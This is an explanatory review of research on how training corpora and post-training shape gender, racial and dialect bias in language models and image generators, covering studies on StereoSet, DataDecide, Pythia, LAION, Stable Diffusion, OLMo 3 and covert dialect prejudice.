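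Yahia and colleagues conjecture that a model picks up stereotypes through the same process that teaches it to write, because both depend on which words often appear together. They tested this on pairs of sentences from StereoSet, such as one in which Italy is full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. For this pair, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" with each adjective and subtracted the value for "diligent" from the value for "lazy". They used samples of the models' own training corpora and counted two words as co-occurring if they were within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the model favoured the stereotype most in the pairs with the largest differences.

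The correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. It was absent in untrained models, consistently present from step 2,000 of training, and lasted through post-training. It held for most kinds of bias in both families of models.

This is better evidence than a comparison of two ethnic groups, but still a correlation. A corpus in which "lazy" often appears near "Italy" may also contain jokes, travel stories and arguments that convey the stereotype without using either word, and the model could have learned it from those. The parallel rise of bias and language ability is even weaker evidence, since almost anything that increases early in training will correlate with anything else that does.

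### Twenty-five corpora

A more direct approach is to change the corpus and see whether the model changes. DataDecide is a public collection of models with the same design and amount of training but different training corpora. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 of them, each with about a billion parameters. Some of the corpora mixed Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, another large collection of web text. For others, the developers used a quality classifier to filter either DCLM-Baseline or a combination of the Falcon corpus and Common Crawl pages.

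| Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma only | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% DCLM-Baseline, 75% Dolma | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% of each | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% DCLM-Baseline, 25% Dolma | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| DCLM-Baseline only | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational value | 52.00% | 59.97% |
| Falcon and Common Crawl | 56.05% | 61.68% |
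| Falcon and Common Crawl, top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 59.75% | 63.68% |

The CrowS-Pairs score rose steadily as DCLM-Baseline replaced Dolma. The StereoSet score went up and down, and was higher for the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline than for either corpus alone. The same classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for Falcon and Common Crawl but lowered it by 1.85 for DCLM-Baseline. It raised the StereoSet score for both. When the developers left Reddit out of Dolma, the gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions.

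Many of these differences may be noise. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, and DataDecide's developers trained each model in this comparison from a single random starting point. Yahia and colleagues used ten smaller Pythia models, all trained on the same corpus, to measure how much the starting point matters. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.84% to 52.77%, a spread of almost four points, which is wider than the largest change from the DCLM classifier. For stereotypes about physical appearance, which have only 72 pairs, the spread was 19 points.

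Keeping only the most educational 3% of DCLM-Baseline lowered its CrowS-Pairs score by more than seven points, well outside the margins of error, though its StereoSet score fell by only two. But FineWeb-Edu, a corpus built by the same kind of selection, scored 57.19% and 61.40% on the same tests, close to the average for all 25 corpora. It also had by far the smallest share of African American Language of any corpus that Deas and colleagues examined. A lower stereotype score does not show that a corpus represents people well, because a model can also score lower after its developers have removed much of what those people wrote.

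The DataDecide comparisons are experiments, so they can show that changing the corpus changes a model's scores. They are less informative about why, because replacing Dolma with DCLM-Baseline changes the topics, the writing style and the range of authors along with any stereotypes.

### Swapping pronouns late in training

The Pythia models allow a much narrower change to the training text. Their developers published the text, the exact order in which each model was trained on it, and 154 checkpoints per model, so anyone can return to an earlier checkpoint, alter the remaining text and rerun the rest of the training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, did this with models of four sizes, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones over the last 7% of pretraining. For one model they also made the same change over the last 21%. Everything else stayed the same, so any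 consistent difference from the original models came from the pronouns.

WinoBias tests whether a model matches pronouns with occupations in the stereotyped way. The retrained models did so less often at every size, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, switched from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. Gender bias scores on CrowS-Pairs, another test, also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased before retraining. Performance on a general language test changed only slightly.

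This result is the strongest evidence here that word frequencies in a corpus cause bias in a model. It also qualifies the finding that models learn stereotypes early, since text from the last 7% of pretraining was enough to weaken associations the model had learned earlier. Scores in an ordinary training run may level off simply because the later text contains the same associations as the earlier text.

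The experiment has limits. Biderman and colleagues had to adapt both tests, which other researchers had designed for a different kind of model, and they could not tell whether the fluctuations in the CrowS-Pairs scores were real or due to an unreliable test. The swap also made "she" more common next to every occupation, so it shows that the overall frequency of feminine pronouns matters but does not isolate the specific link between "nurse" and "she" that PMI measures. Isolating that link would require changing the pronouns near some occupations but not others, while keeping the overall totals the same.

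The experiment is more useful as a test of cause and effect than as a remedy. No developer would want a corpus in which almost nobody is "he", and a model that has reversed a stereotype still treats men and women differently.

### What remains after post-training

The smallest OLMo 2 model scored 59.7% overall on CrowS-Pairs both before and after post-training, but its scores for individual categories changed. They fell by almost four points for race and more than seven for sexual orientation, and rose by nearly five for nationality. Some of these categories are small, and the fall for sexual orientation amounts to seven sentence pairs out of 93.

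Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal processing of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, using versions from before and after post-training. They fed each model a pair of sentences and disrupted its processing of the word for the group or person, such as "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original internal values at one point in the network at a time to see where this brought the preference back. These points were almost the same before and after post-training. Values copied from either version into the other restored the preference about as well as the receiving model's own values did.

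Because these tests altered the models' calculations rather than their training data, they show where in the network a preference depends on but can't identify the text that produced it. Post-training changed the strength of the preferences modestly, and not always in the same direction. Stereotypes about professions grew 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2. The researchers conclude that effectively reducing bias requires changes during pretraining. Their evidence supports this for the kinds of post-training these models received, but it doesn't show whether post-training aimed specifically at stereotypes would do better.

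Yahia and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Thaler and colleagues, whose post-trained models wrote about women far more often than the base model did. But the two studies used different models and measurements. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of prewritten sentences, while Thaler and colleagues counted men and women in newly generated text. Suppose women make up 70% of the nurses and 10% of the mechanics in a base model's text, and post-training raises those figures to 95% and 35%. Women would appear much more often in both jobs, but the model would still associate women with nursing far more than with car repair.

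OLMo 7B Instruct showed a similar pattern. Women's share of the texts it generated was 52 percentage points higher than in the corpus for jobs in the life and social sciences, but only seven points higher for installation and repair, where about two-thirds of the texts were still about men.

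## How captioned images shape generated pictures

Image generators also learn to associate jobs with men or women, but from captioned pictures. A picture of an engineer usually shows the engineer's sex, which a sentence about an engineer can leave out. If a prompt doesn't ask for a man or a woman, the training pictures largely determine which one appears.

### What captions leave out

Many image generators use diffusion. In training, the software adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often in 20 to 30 steps, using the model's predictions guided by the user's prompt. A different starting pattern of noise gives a different picture.

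Web captions often omit what is obvious in the picture, and they do so more often for some people than for others. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that captions on training pictures of mechanics stated the person's gender for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men, presumably because a female mechanic seemed more worth remarking on.

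Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 250 of them women, and the captions state the person's gender for 68% of the women (170) and 30% of the men (225). The other 605 captions mention a mechanic without stating gender, and only 80 of their pictures, or 13%, show women. The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't state gender either, so a generator that had learned the corpus perfectly would draw a woman about 13% of the time, although women are 25% of the mechanics in its data.

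### Labelling 200 million people

Few image datasets record who appears in the pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) recorded this for LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from Common Crawl. The collection supplies only the captions and the pictures' web addresses, and pictures disappear from the web over time, but the researchers had a copy from September 2022 with 90.7% of the pictures.

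Object-detection software first drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software's gender labels for boxes that small did not reliably match human judgements. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. Three AI models then labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 boxes that all three models had labelled the same way (or only two of the three, for some of the mixed boxes) and used most of them to train a classifier, which labelled the whole collection. They labelled race and ethnicity in a similar way, with seven categories. All these labels are based on people's appearance and may not match how those people would describe themselves.

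The gender labels seem reliable. The classifier gave the agreed label to 97.2% of the boxes set aside for testing. That test was easier than the real task because it left out most of the pictures on which the three models had disagreed. However, the classifier also scored 95% and 90% on two other datasets. Two people checked 648 pictures and found that it had not mistaken any men for women or women for men. Most of its errors were in pictures that they considered unclear or mixed, such as those where it had guessed from the clothes of someone mostly hidden from view.

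The race labels are less certain. The classifier was 87.4% accurate on its own test. Its agreement with the two human checkers averaged 0.638, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the checkers' agreement with each other was 0.654. The classifier agreed with the checkers almost as much as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about someone's race from a photograph.

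### Who appears, and with which words

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear, so women were about 45% of the people with a clear label. An imbalance that small could not by itself make a generator draw nearly every engineer as a man. The words used in captions for images of men and women are a more likely cause.

White people were in about 28% of the boxes, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes gave no clear indication of race.

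Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "arrest". They compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its usual share of the corpus:

| Perceived group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
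| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A 206% increase roughly triples a group's share. If Middle Eastern people were 2% of those in the corpus, they would be about 6% of those pictured with crime words.

These captions do not necessarily call the person pictured a criminal. The word list includes "prosecution" and "assault", which can match captions about lawyers and victims, and "battery", which often has nothing to do with crime. A model could still learn the association, because it trains on the picture and caption without any account of the person's role in the story. Captions also differed in tone. Among those that were not neutral, 21% of captions for women were negative, compared with 33% for men and 40% for Middle Eastern people.

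### Predicting a model's bias from the corpus

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether these patterns reappear in trained models. They used lists of adjectives, words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and other terms. For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. About 2,600 words met the minimum of 100 appearances for this calculation.

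They compared these shares with the behaviour of two kinds of model. The first, CLIP, only measures how similar pictures and texts are, by turning both into lists of numbers. Its training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. The researchers measured whether CLIP rated each word as more similar to pictures of women or of men. The second was the picture generator Stable Diffusion. They had two early versions, 1.1 and 1.4, produce 100 pictures for each word, and counted the women.

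| Model | Share of variation in gender bias that a straight line predicts |
|---|---|
| CLIP, tested with three sets of pictures | 57%, 64% and 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 63% |

These percentages are R² values, which measure how well a straight line through the data predicts differences between words. Suppose the share of women in the pictures generated for a word typically differs from the average by 30 percentage points. With an R² of 0.64, predictions from the corpus would typically be off by 18 points (30 × √0.36). They would be useful for ranking words from most male to most female, but often quite wrong about a particular word.

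An R² of 0.64 does not show that the data caused 64% of the bias, because Girrbach and colleagues did not change the corpus and retrain a model. Other researchers did this with Pythia, swapping pronouns in its training text. The two versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection that the researchers expected to be similar to LAION-400M. Another large collection of web pictures might predict the models' output equally well. The models also process prompts with a part of CLIP that OpenAI trained on private data, so some of their associations could come from that data.

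The measurements may also be slightly biased, because one of the three models that helped label the corpus also labelled the men and women in the generated pictures. If that model tends to mislabel male cooks as women, for instance, it would raise both figures for "cook" and make the corpus and the generator look more alike than they are.

The unexplained variation has several possible sources. A word can pick up an association indirectly. For example, "stethoscope" may rarely appear with a stated gender but often appear with "nurse". The relationship might also be curved, although allowing for curves added only one to three points to the R². Other possibilities are the order in which pictures appear in training, how often they appear, amplification by the model, and errors in the labels. Chance also adds variation, since a share based on 100 generated pictures has a margin of error of up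 to ten points.

The test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. If a group appears in 1% of a word's 200 usable pictures, only two pictures show that group. One more or one fewer would change the apparent association by half, so a correlation based on such small counts would be weak evidence about either the corpus or the model.

### Do generators exaggerate their data?

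A high R² is compatible with a great deal of bias amplification. A generator that doubled every imbalance, turning 40% women into 30% and 30% into 10%, would fit a straight line perfectly. Seshadri and colleagues therefore measured amplification directly, for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each occupation, amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, 25% of the training pictures showed women but only 10% of the generated ones did, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

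Women made up 40% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions stated a gender, but only 10% in those whose captions didn't. They also made up 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures, because the generator had reproduced the share from the training pictures whose captions, like the prompt, didn't state a gender.

The researchers also found differences in meaning. Training captions with the word "president" included presidents of companies and sports organisations, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" mostly produced heads of state. They tried several ways of matching the captions to the prompts more closely, then averaged the results over the occupations and four prompts:

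| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |

Finally, using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced the amplification to 0.68 points. Part of this drop was inevitable, because a caption that specifies a woman nearly always produces a picture of one. With captions that did not mention gender, the amplification was 2.05 points, still far below the original 12.57.

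Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing prompts with captions of a different kind. The amplification that remained after both adjustments was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" someone. Seshadri and colleagues could not explain the difference. The averages exclude occupations that leaned towards men in the training pictures and women in the generated ones, or the reverse.

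This helps find the cause, but it makes no difference to someone who asks for a picture of an engineer. The picture still shows a woman only one time in ten, even though one in four engineers in the training corpus is a woman.

### Larger collections of pictures

As with text, adding more pictures of the same kind would not weaken an association. LAION-2B, with about two billion English captions, is about five times the size of LAION-400M. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2023) found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in LAION-2B's captions than in LAION-400M's.

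*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compares CLIP models of the same design trained on the two collections. The researchers tested the models on standardised photographs of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. For each face, the model chose the best match from eight labels: "human being", "criminal", "thief", "suspicious person" and four for animals. The table gives the share of men whom each model labelled "criminal".

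| Model | Black men, LAION-400M | Black men, LAION-2B | White men, LAION-400M | White men, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12% | 77% | 8% | 61% |
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99% | 80% | 89% | 33% |

With more data, the large model used the "criminal" label far more often and the small ones used it less. The gap between Black and white men widened from four points to 16 in the large model and narrowed slightly in ViT-B-16. In ViT-B-32, it widened from ten points to 46, even though the model used the label less often overall.

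These percentages depend heavily on the labels. If "man in a grey T-shirt" had been an option, the model might rarely have applied "criminal", and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results. The difference in how the model labelled Black and white men is better evidence of bias than the rates themselves, because the same eight labels were available for everyone.

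In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) also compared models trained on the two LAION collections. They measured how often models matched faces with words for crime and with flattering or unflattering adjectives, then calculated the relative gap between groups. They conclude that more data made bias worse, reporting that with the larger collection the gender gap doubled in a small model and grew by 14% in a large one. However, of the 24 gaps they measured for gender and race, 14 grew and 10 shrank. They also contradict themselves about whether models trained on LAION have more or less gender bias than those trained on OpenAI's private data.

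The evidence shows that more scraped data does not reliably reduce bias, but it is too inconsistent to show that more data always increases it. How developers choose the data may matter more. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that models tended to be more biased when developers had filtered the training data in sophisticated ways to improve performance. These studies provide only indirect evidence about what a generator would draw, because Birhane and Prabhu examined captions and the others tested models that match pictures with text.

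### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and later generators produce far more realistic pictures. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested five of the highest-ranked downloadable generators as of September 2025, along with the older Stable Diffusion XL. They requested portraits of people in five hospital jobs and labelled all 15,000 pictures by hand. The table shows the percentage of men in four of the jobs.

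| Generator | Nurses | Surgeons | Hospital directors | Paramedics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 0% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 0% | 100% | 43% | 93% |
| Qwen-Image | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0% | 23% | 17% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0% | 97% | 82% | 63% |

None of the 3,000 pictures of nurses showed a man. About 13% of registered nurses in the United States are men, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about 390 men. One possible reason is guidance, a setting in many generators that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, much as a low temperature reduces variety in text. Vandewiele and colleagues did not test this explanation.

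FLUX generated mostly women as surgeons, directors and paramedics, so a male majority in pictures of these jobs is not inevitable. Without access to its training data, nobody can tell whether this came from that data or from later adjustments. Asking for a "corporate" portrait instead of a "beautiful" one raised the share of men among FLUX's surgeons from 5% to 67%, and among Stable Diffusion 3.5's paramedics from 21% to 94%.

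Newer versions of a generator are not always more balanced. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to produce 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, ten traditionally held mostly by men and ten mostly by women.

| Version | Pictures showing men |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% |
| XL | 81.0% |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% |

Even in the ten traditionally female occupations, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. Women are 82% of American social workers but were only 22% of those in version 2.1's pictures. They are 48% of scientists, compared with 1% to 18% in the pictures, depending on the version. Gupta and Brown call such gaps amplification, but they compared the pictures with the workforce, not the training data, so the gaps combine any bias in the training data with any the model added. They also ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels,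 well below the resolution Stable Diffusion XL was designed for, which may have affected that version's results.

There is less evidence about generators that companies offer only as online services. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) included OpenAI's older DALL-E 3 and found a significant departure from an even split in more than 110 of 120 combinations of generator and profession. Accurate pictures of the nursing workforce would also depart from an even split. Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five strongly stereotyped occupations. They report 68.5% men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models, but the GPT-image-1 figure comes from only 100 pictures, and no count out of 100 gives exactly 68.5%.

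Neither of these tests covers the image generators that OpenAI and Google offered in late 2026. Results from those generators would also be harder to trace to the training data, because a company can rewrite a user's prompt before the generator receives it. Companies also adjust their models after the main training, and Google's efforts to make Gemini's pictures of people more diverse caused a public controversy in 2024.

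## What post-training does to bias learned from the corpus

Chatbot users almost always see the output of a base model that has gone through post-training. Post-training usually has three stages: training on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers use it partly to reduce the bias a model has learned from its corpus, but each stage adds new data, which can have its own skew.

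### How each stage can add a skew

The first stage works like pretraining on a smaller corpus. If 60% of the stories among the example answers are about women, the share of the model's own stories that are about women moves towards 60%. In large collections, another language model often writes the answers, and its leanings can pass to the new model. The choice of prompts also matters, since requests for romantic fiction and requests for help with code produce different casts of characters.

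Preference pairs can push a model well beyond the proportions in the data. Suppose judges compare stories that differ only in the main character's gender, and they choose the one about a woman a share p of the time. In direct preference optimization, the model that fits those choices best has

new odds = old odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

The odds here are the chance of a story about a woman divided by the chance of one about a man, and β is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common value, if judges choose the woman's story 55% of the time, training multiplies the odds by 7.4. A model that began with an even split would end up writing about women in 88% of its stories. Real training may shift the model much less, but a preference too slight for anyone to notice in the pairs could still be obvious in the output.

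Developers publish little about who judges their models' answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, looked for bias in 17 reward models, which learn from preference pairs to score any answer. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite everything in African American Language. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the rewrite, by four percentage points on average. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied the PIN higher in the rewritten version.

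The 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of an answer than to the rewritten one. However, speakers of the dialect had rated similar rewriting at only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs that people had written, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. Some of the original penalty was therefore probably for awkward text. (The human-written test had its own weakness, because the reward models scored those texts without any prompt.)

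Training on tasks with checkable answers does not directly favor either gender, since a correct sum earns the same reward whether the problem is about Ben or Julia. But this training makes everything in a successful answer more likely, including features that had nothing to do with its success.

### Fictional workers in OLMo 3

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, October 2026) traced gender bias through all three stages. The researchers used the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 because the Allen Institute had released the base model, a checkpoint after each stage and the training data. They asked each of the four checkpoints for short stories about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education, and collected 19,200 stories at four temperatures.

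The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the stories and left it open for the other half. For the open half, a separate language model inferred the gender from names, pronouns and other cues in the story. When Gadhia and colleagues tested this model on the stories with a stated gender, it was correct 90.5% of the time.

Where the prompt left gender open, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the example answers, 2.77 times after the preference pairs and 3.14 times after the checkable tasks. What that does to a percentage depends on the starting point:

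| Women's share in the base model | After example answers | After preference pairs | After checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

Most of the change came in the first stage. The later increases are less certain, because the three ratios have wide and overlapping margins of error. The last ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.14 to 4.62.

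Occupation mattered far more than the stage of training. The odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.23 times as high for an engineer, 0.016 for a mechanic and 0.006 for a carpenter. If half of the artists were women, then 89% of the secretaries would be, 19% of the engineers and fewer than 1% of the carpenters. These ratios combine all four checkpoints, so they can't show whether the gaps between jobs narrowed during post-training. In the results for individual checkpoints, women remained rarest in male-dominated jobs.

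The models wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would predict in all but the most male-dominated occupations. This excess began before post-training and grew at every stage. For nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues first considered, the base model's output had a higher share of women than the actual workforce. The base version of the earlier OLMo 7B leaned towards men. The difference might come from the instructions and worked reasoning that the institute added late in OLMo 3's base training, or from the prompts, which asked the model to fill in missing details and gave gender as an example.

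Post-training also affected stories whose prompt stated the gender. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the stories from one prompt differed in meaning. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. At the three later checkpoints, stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than in the base model. Stories about women were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, but their variety was not measurably different from the base model's after the other two. Stories about men therefore ended up about half a standard deviation more varied than stories about women. This gap did not appear when the model chose the gender itself, so a test that only counts women in open-ended stories would miss it.

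### Looking for the cause

Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "aunt", and 2,239,724 male ones in the data for the first stage, about 2.1 million prompts with example answers. This 7.7% surplus is far too small to account for the shift, since a model that matched it would write about women 52% of the time. Mentions of the 15 occupations mostly leaned towards men, the opposite direction from the shift.

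This rules out a simple explanation, but the example answers could still be responsible. Gadhia and colleagues labelled the occupations using only the user's side of each exchange, whereas fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce the answers. The workers in those answers could be mostly women even if the workers in the prompts are mostly men. The researchers also did not examine the data for the later two stages.

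Several explanations remain possible, and each suggests a test:

| Possible cause | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Most invented characters in the example answers are women | Count them, change their gender and retrain |
| Another model wrote many of the answers and favoured women | Substitute answers from people or a different model and retrain |
| Examples that reject stereotypes taught a general habit of choosing women | Remove those examples and retrain |
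| Judges slightly preferred stories about women | Show them the same stories with the gender changed |
| The base model received a different kind of prompt | Give every checkpoint the same prompt |
| Post-training exaggerated a lean the base model already had | See whether mostly male jobs became even more male |

A weakness of the study is that it didn't prompt all the checkpoints the same way. The base model got a passage to continue, ending with the first words of the story, while the three later checkpoints got an instruction to write a story. Some of the jump to 2.31 could come from that difference. The difference can't explain the rise from 2.31 to 3.14, since the later checkpoints all had the same instruction, but that smaller rise might be chance.

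The preference stage multiplied the odds by only about 1.2. With β at 0.1, the formula above gives that shift if judges choose the woman's story just 50.5% of the time. A bias that small would be very hard to detect, because an auditor would need tens of thousands of pairs to tell it from an even split.

The evidence counts against the idea that post-training exaggerates an existing lean. Women's share rose across occupations, including those where men were the majority. Exaggeration should also make the models' word choices more predictable, but they became less so. The invented characters in the example answers seem the best place to look next, because most of the change came when the models were trained on those answers. Stories make up so little of such a collection that a strong lean in them might barely affect the total word count. Nobody has yet done the retraining needed to settle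 the question.

These results, like those of Thaler and colleagues for OLMo 7B, do not contradict Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training hardly changes a model's overall benchmark score. That score does not measure how often women appear in stories. Tripling the odds that a character is a woman in every occupation would still leave the odds for a nurse more than a thousand times those for a carpenter.

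### Stereotypes that dialect brings out

Post-training includes many prompts that name a group, which gives the model an obvious cue to be careful. Stereotypes can survive where the prompt offers only an indirect cue. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), using a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers who say similar things in different dialects.

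They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and other tweets in both dialects that were not translations of each other. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities each model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

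All of the models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than those Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. In hypothetical decisions, the models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In an invented trial where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the differences between the dialects are more informative than the rates.

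To see what human feedback changes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans, from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive:

| How the prompt indicated the group | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| By naming African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| By dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

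Only the first change is statistically significant. The comparison of the two models by Hofmann and colleagues does not establish that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, meaning prejudice that appears without any mention of race, though they write at one point that such models do. The gap between open and covert stereotypes widened because the open ones improved. The two models also differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

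Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this result occurs because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The covert stereotypes would then come from pretraining, whose corpus includes parodies of the dialect, and post-training would leave them unchanged.

Newer models have the same problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation. Each model rated the tweets from one to five on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. When the models rated each tweet separately, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, by small to moderate amounts. When they rated both tweets in a pair together, the gaps generally widened, by 52% on average for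 DeepSeek-V3. An employer might therefore get more biased results by asking a model to rank applicants against each other than by having it score each one separately.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the gaps larger, which they present as contrary to the earlier results. The results conflict only partly. Hofmann and colleagues had named African Americans and asked what they were like, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labeled a tweet's dialect and asked how polite the tweet was. Naming the dialect also reduced the gaps for two of the three models when they rated tweets separately.

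The researchers then used post-training to target this bias, training Llama to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it rated them side by side, four gaps narrowed and eight widened. Training on examples that address a covert bias can reduce it, but here the improvement did not carry over reliably to a slightly different task.

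### Word lists and workshops

The same split between open and covert bias appears outside dialect. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 several standard bias tests, and it did well. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4's answer noted this 98% of the time. The researchers then tested it and seven other post-trained models with a task based on the Implicit Association Test, a psychology test of how quickly people pair groups with ideas.

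A model can't be timed in the same way, so the prompt gives it a list of words and asks it to write one of two labels after each, such as "Julia" or "Ben". An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), sets out the score:

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype) − 1

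A score of 0 means no association, 1 means every word follows the stereotype, and −1 means every word goes against it. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, for a score of 1.

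Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. They then asked the models to make decisions that seemed harmless. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people, but when asked to assign workshops on weddings and management to Julia and Ben, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white candidate for an executive's. In other tests, models asked to rank résumés have sometimes favoured women instead. The models refused to answer 20% of the decision questions but none of the word lists, which suggests that their safeguards respond to questions that look sensitive.

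The word lists have a weakness, since "black" and "white" are also colours, and English has many phrases in which black is bad. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with its post-trained version on this task. The base model linked "black" to the negative words in 64.1% of its responses, where chance would give 50%. The post-trained version did so in 91.4%, but that fell to 38.5% when the prompts included racial names.

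Sun and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model does not register race when the words are ambiguous, so its safeguards stay inactive. If so, the most extreme scores are a poor guide to how a model treats people whose race is clear. This explanation does not cover the gender results, because "Julia" and "Ben" are not ambiguous.

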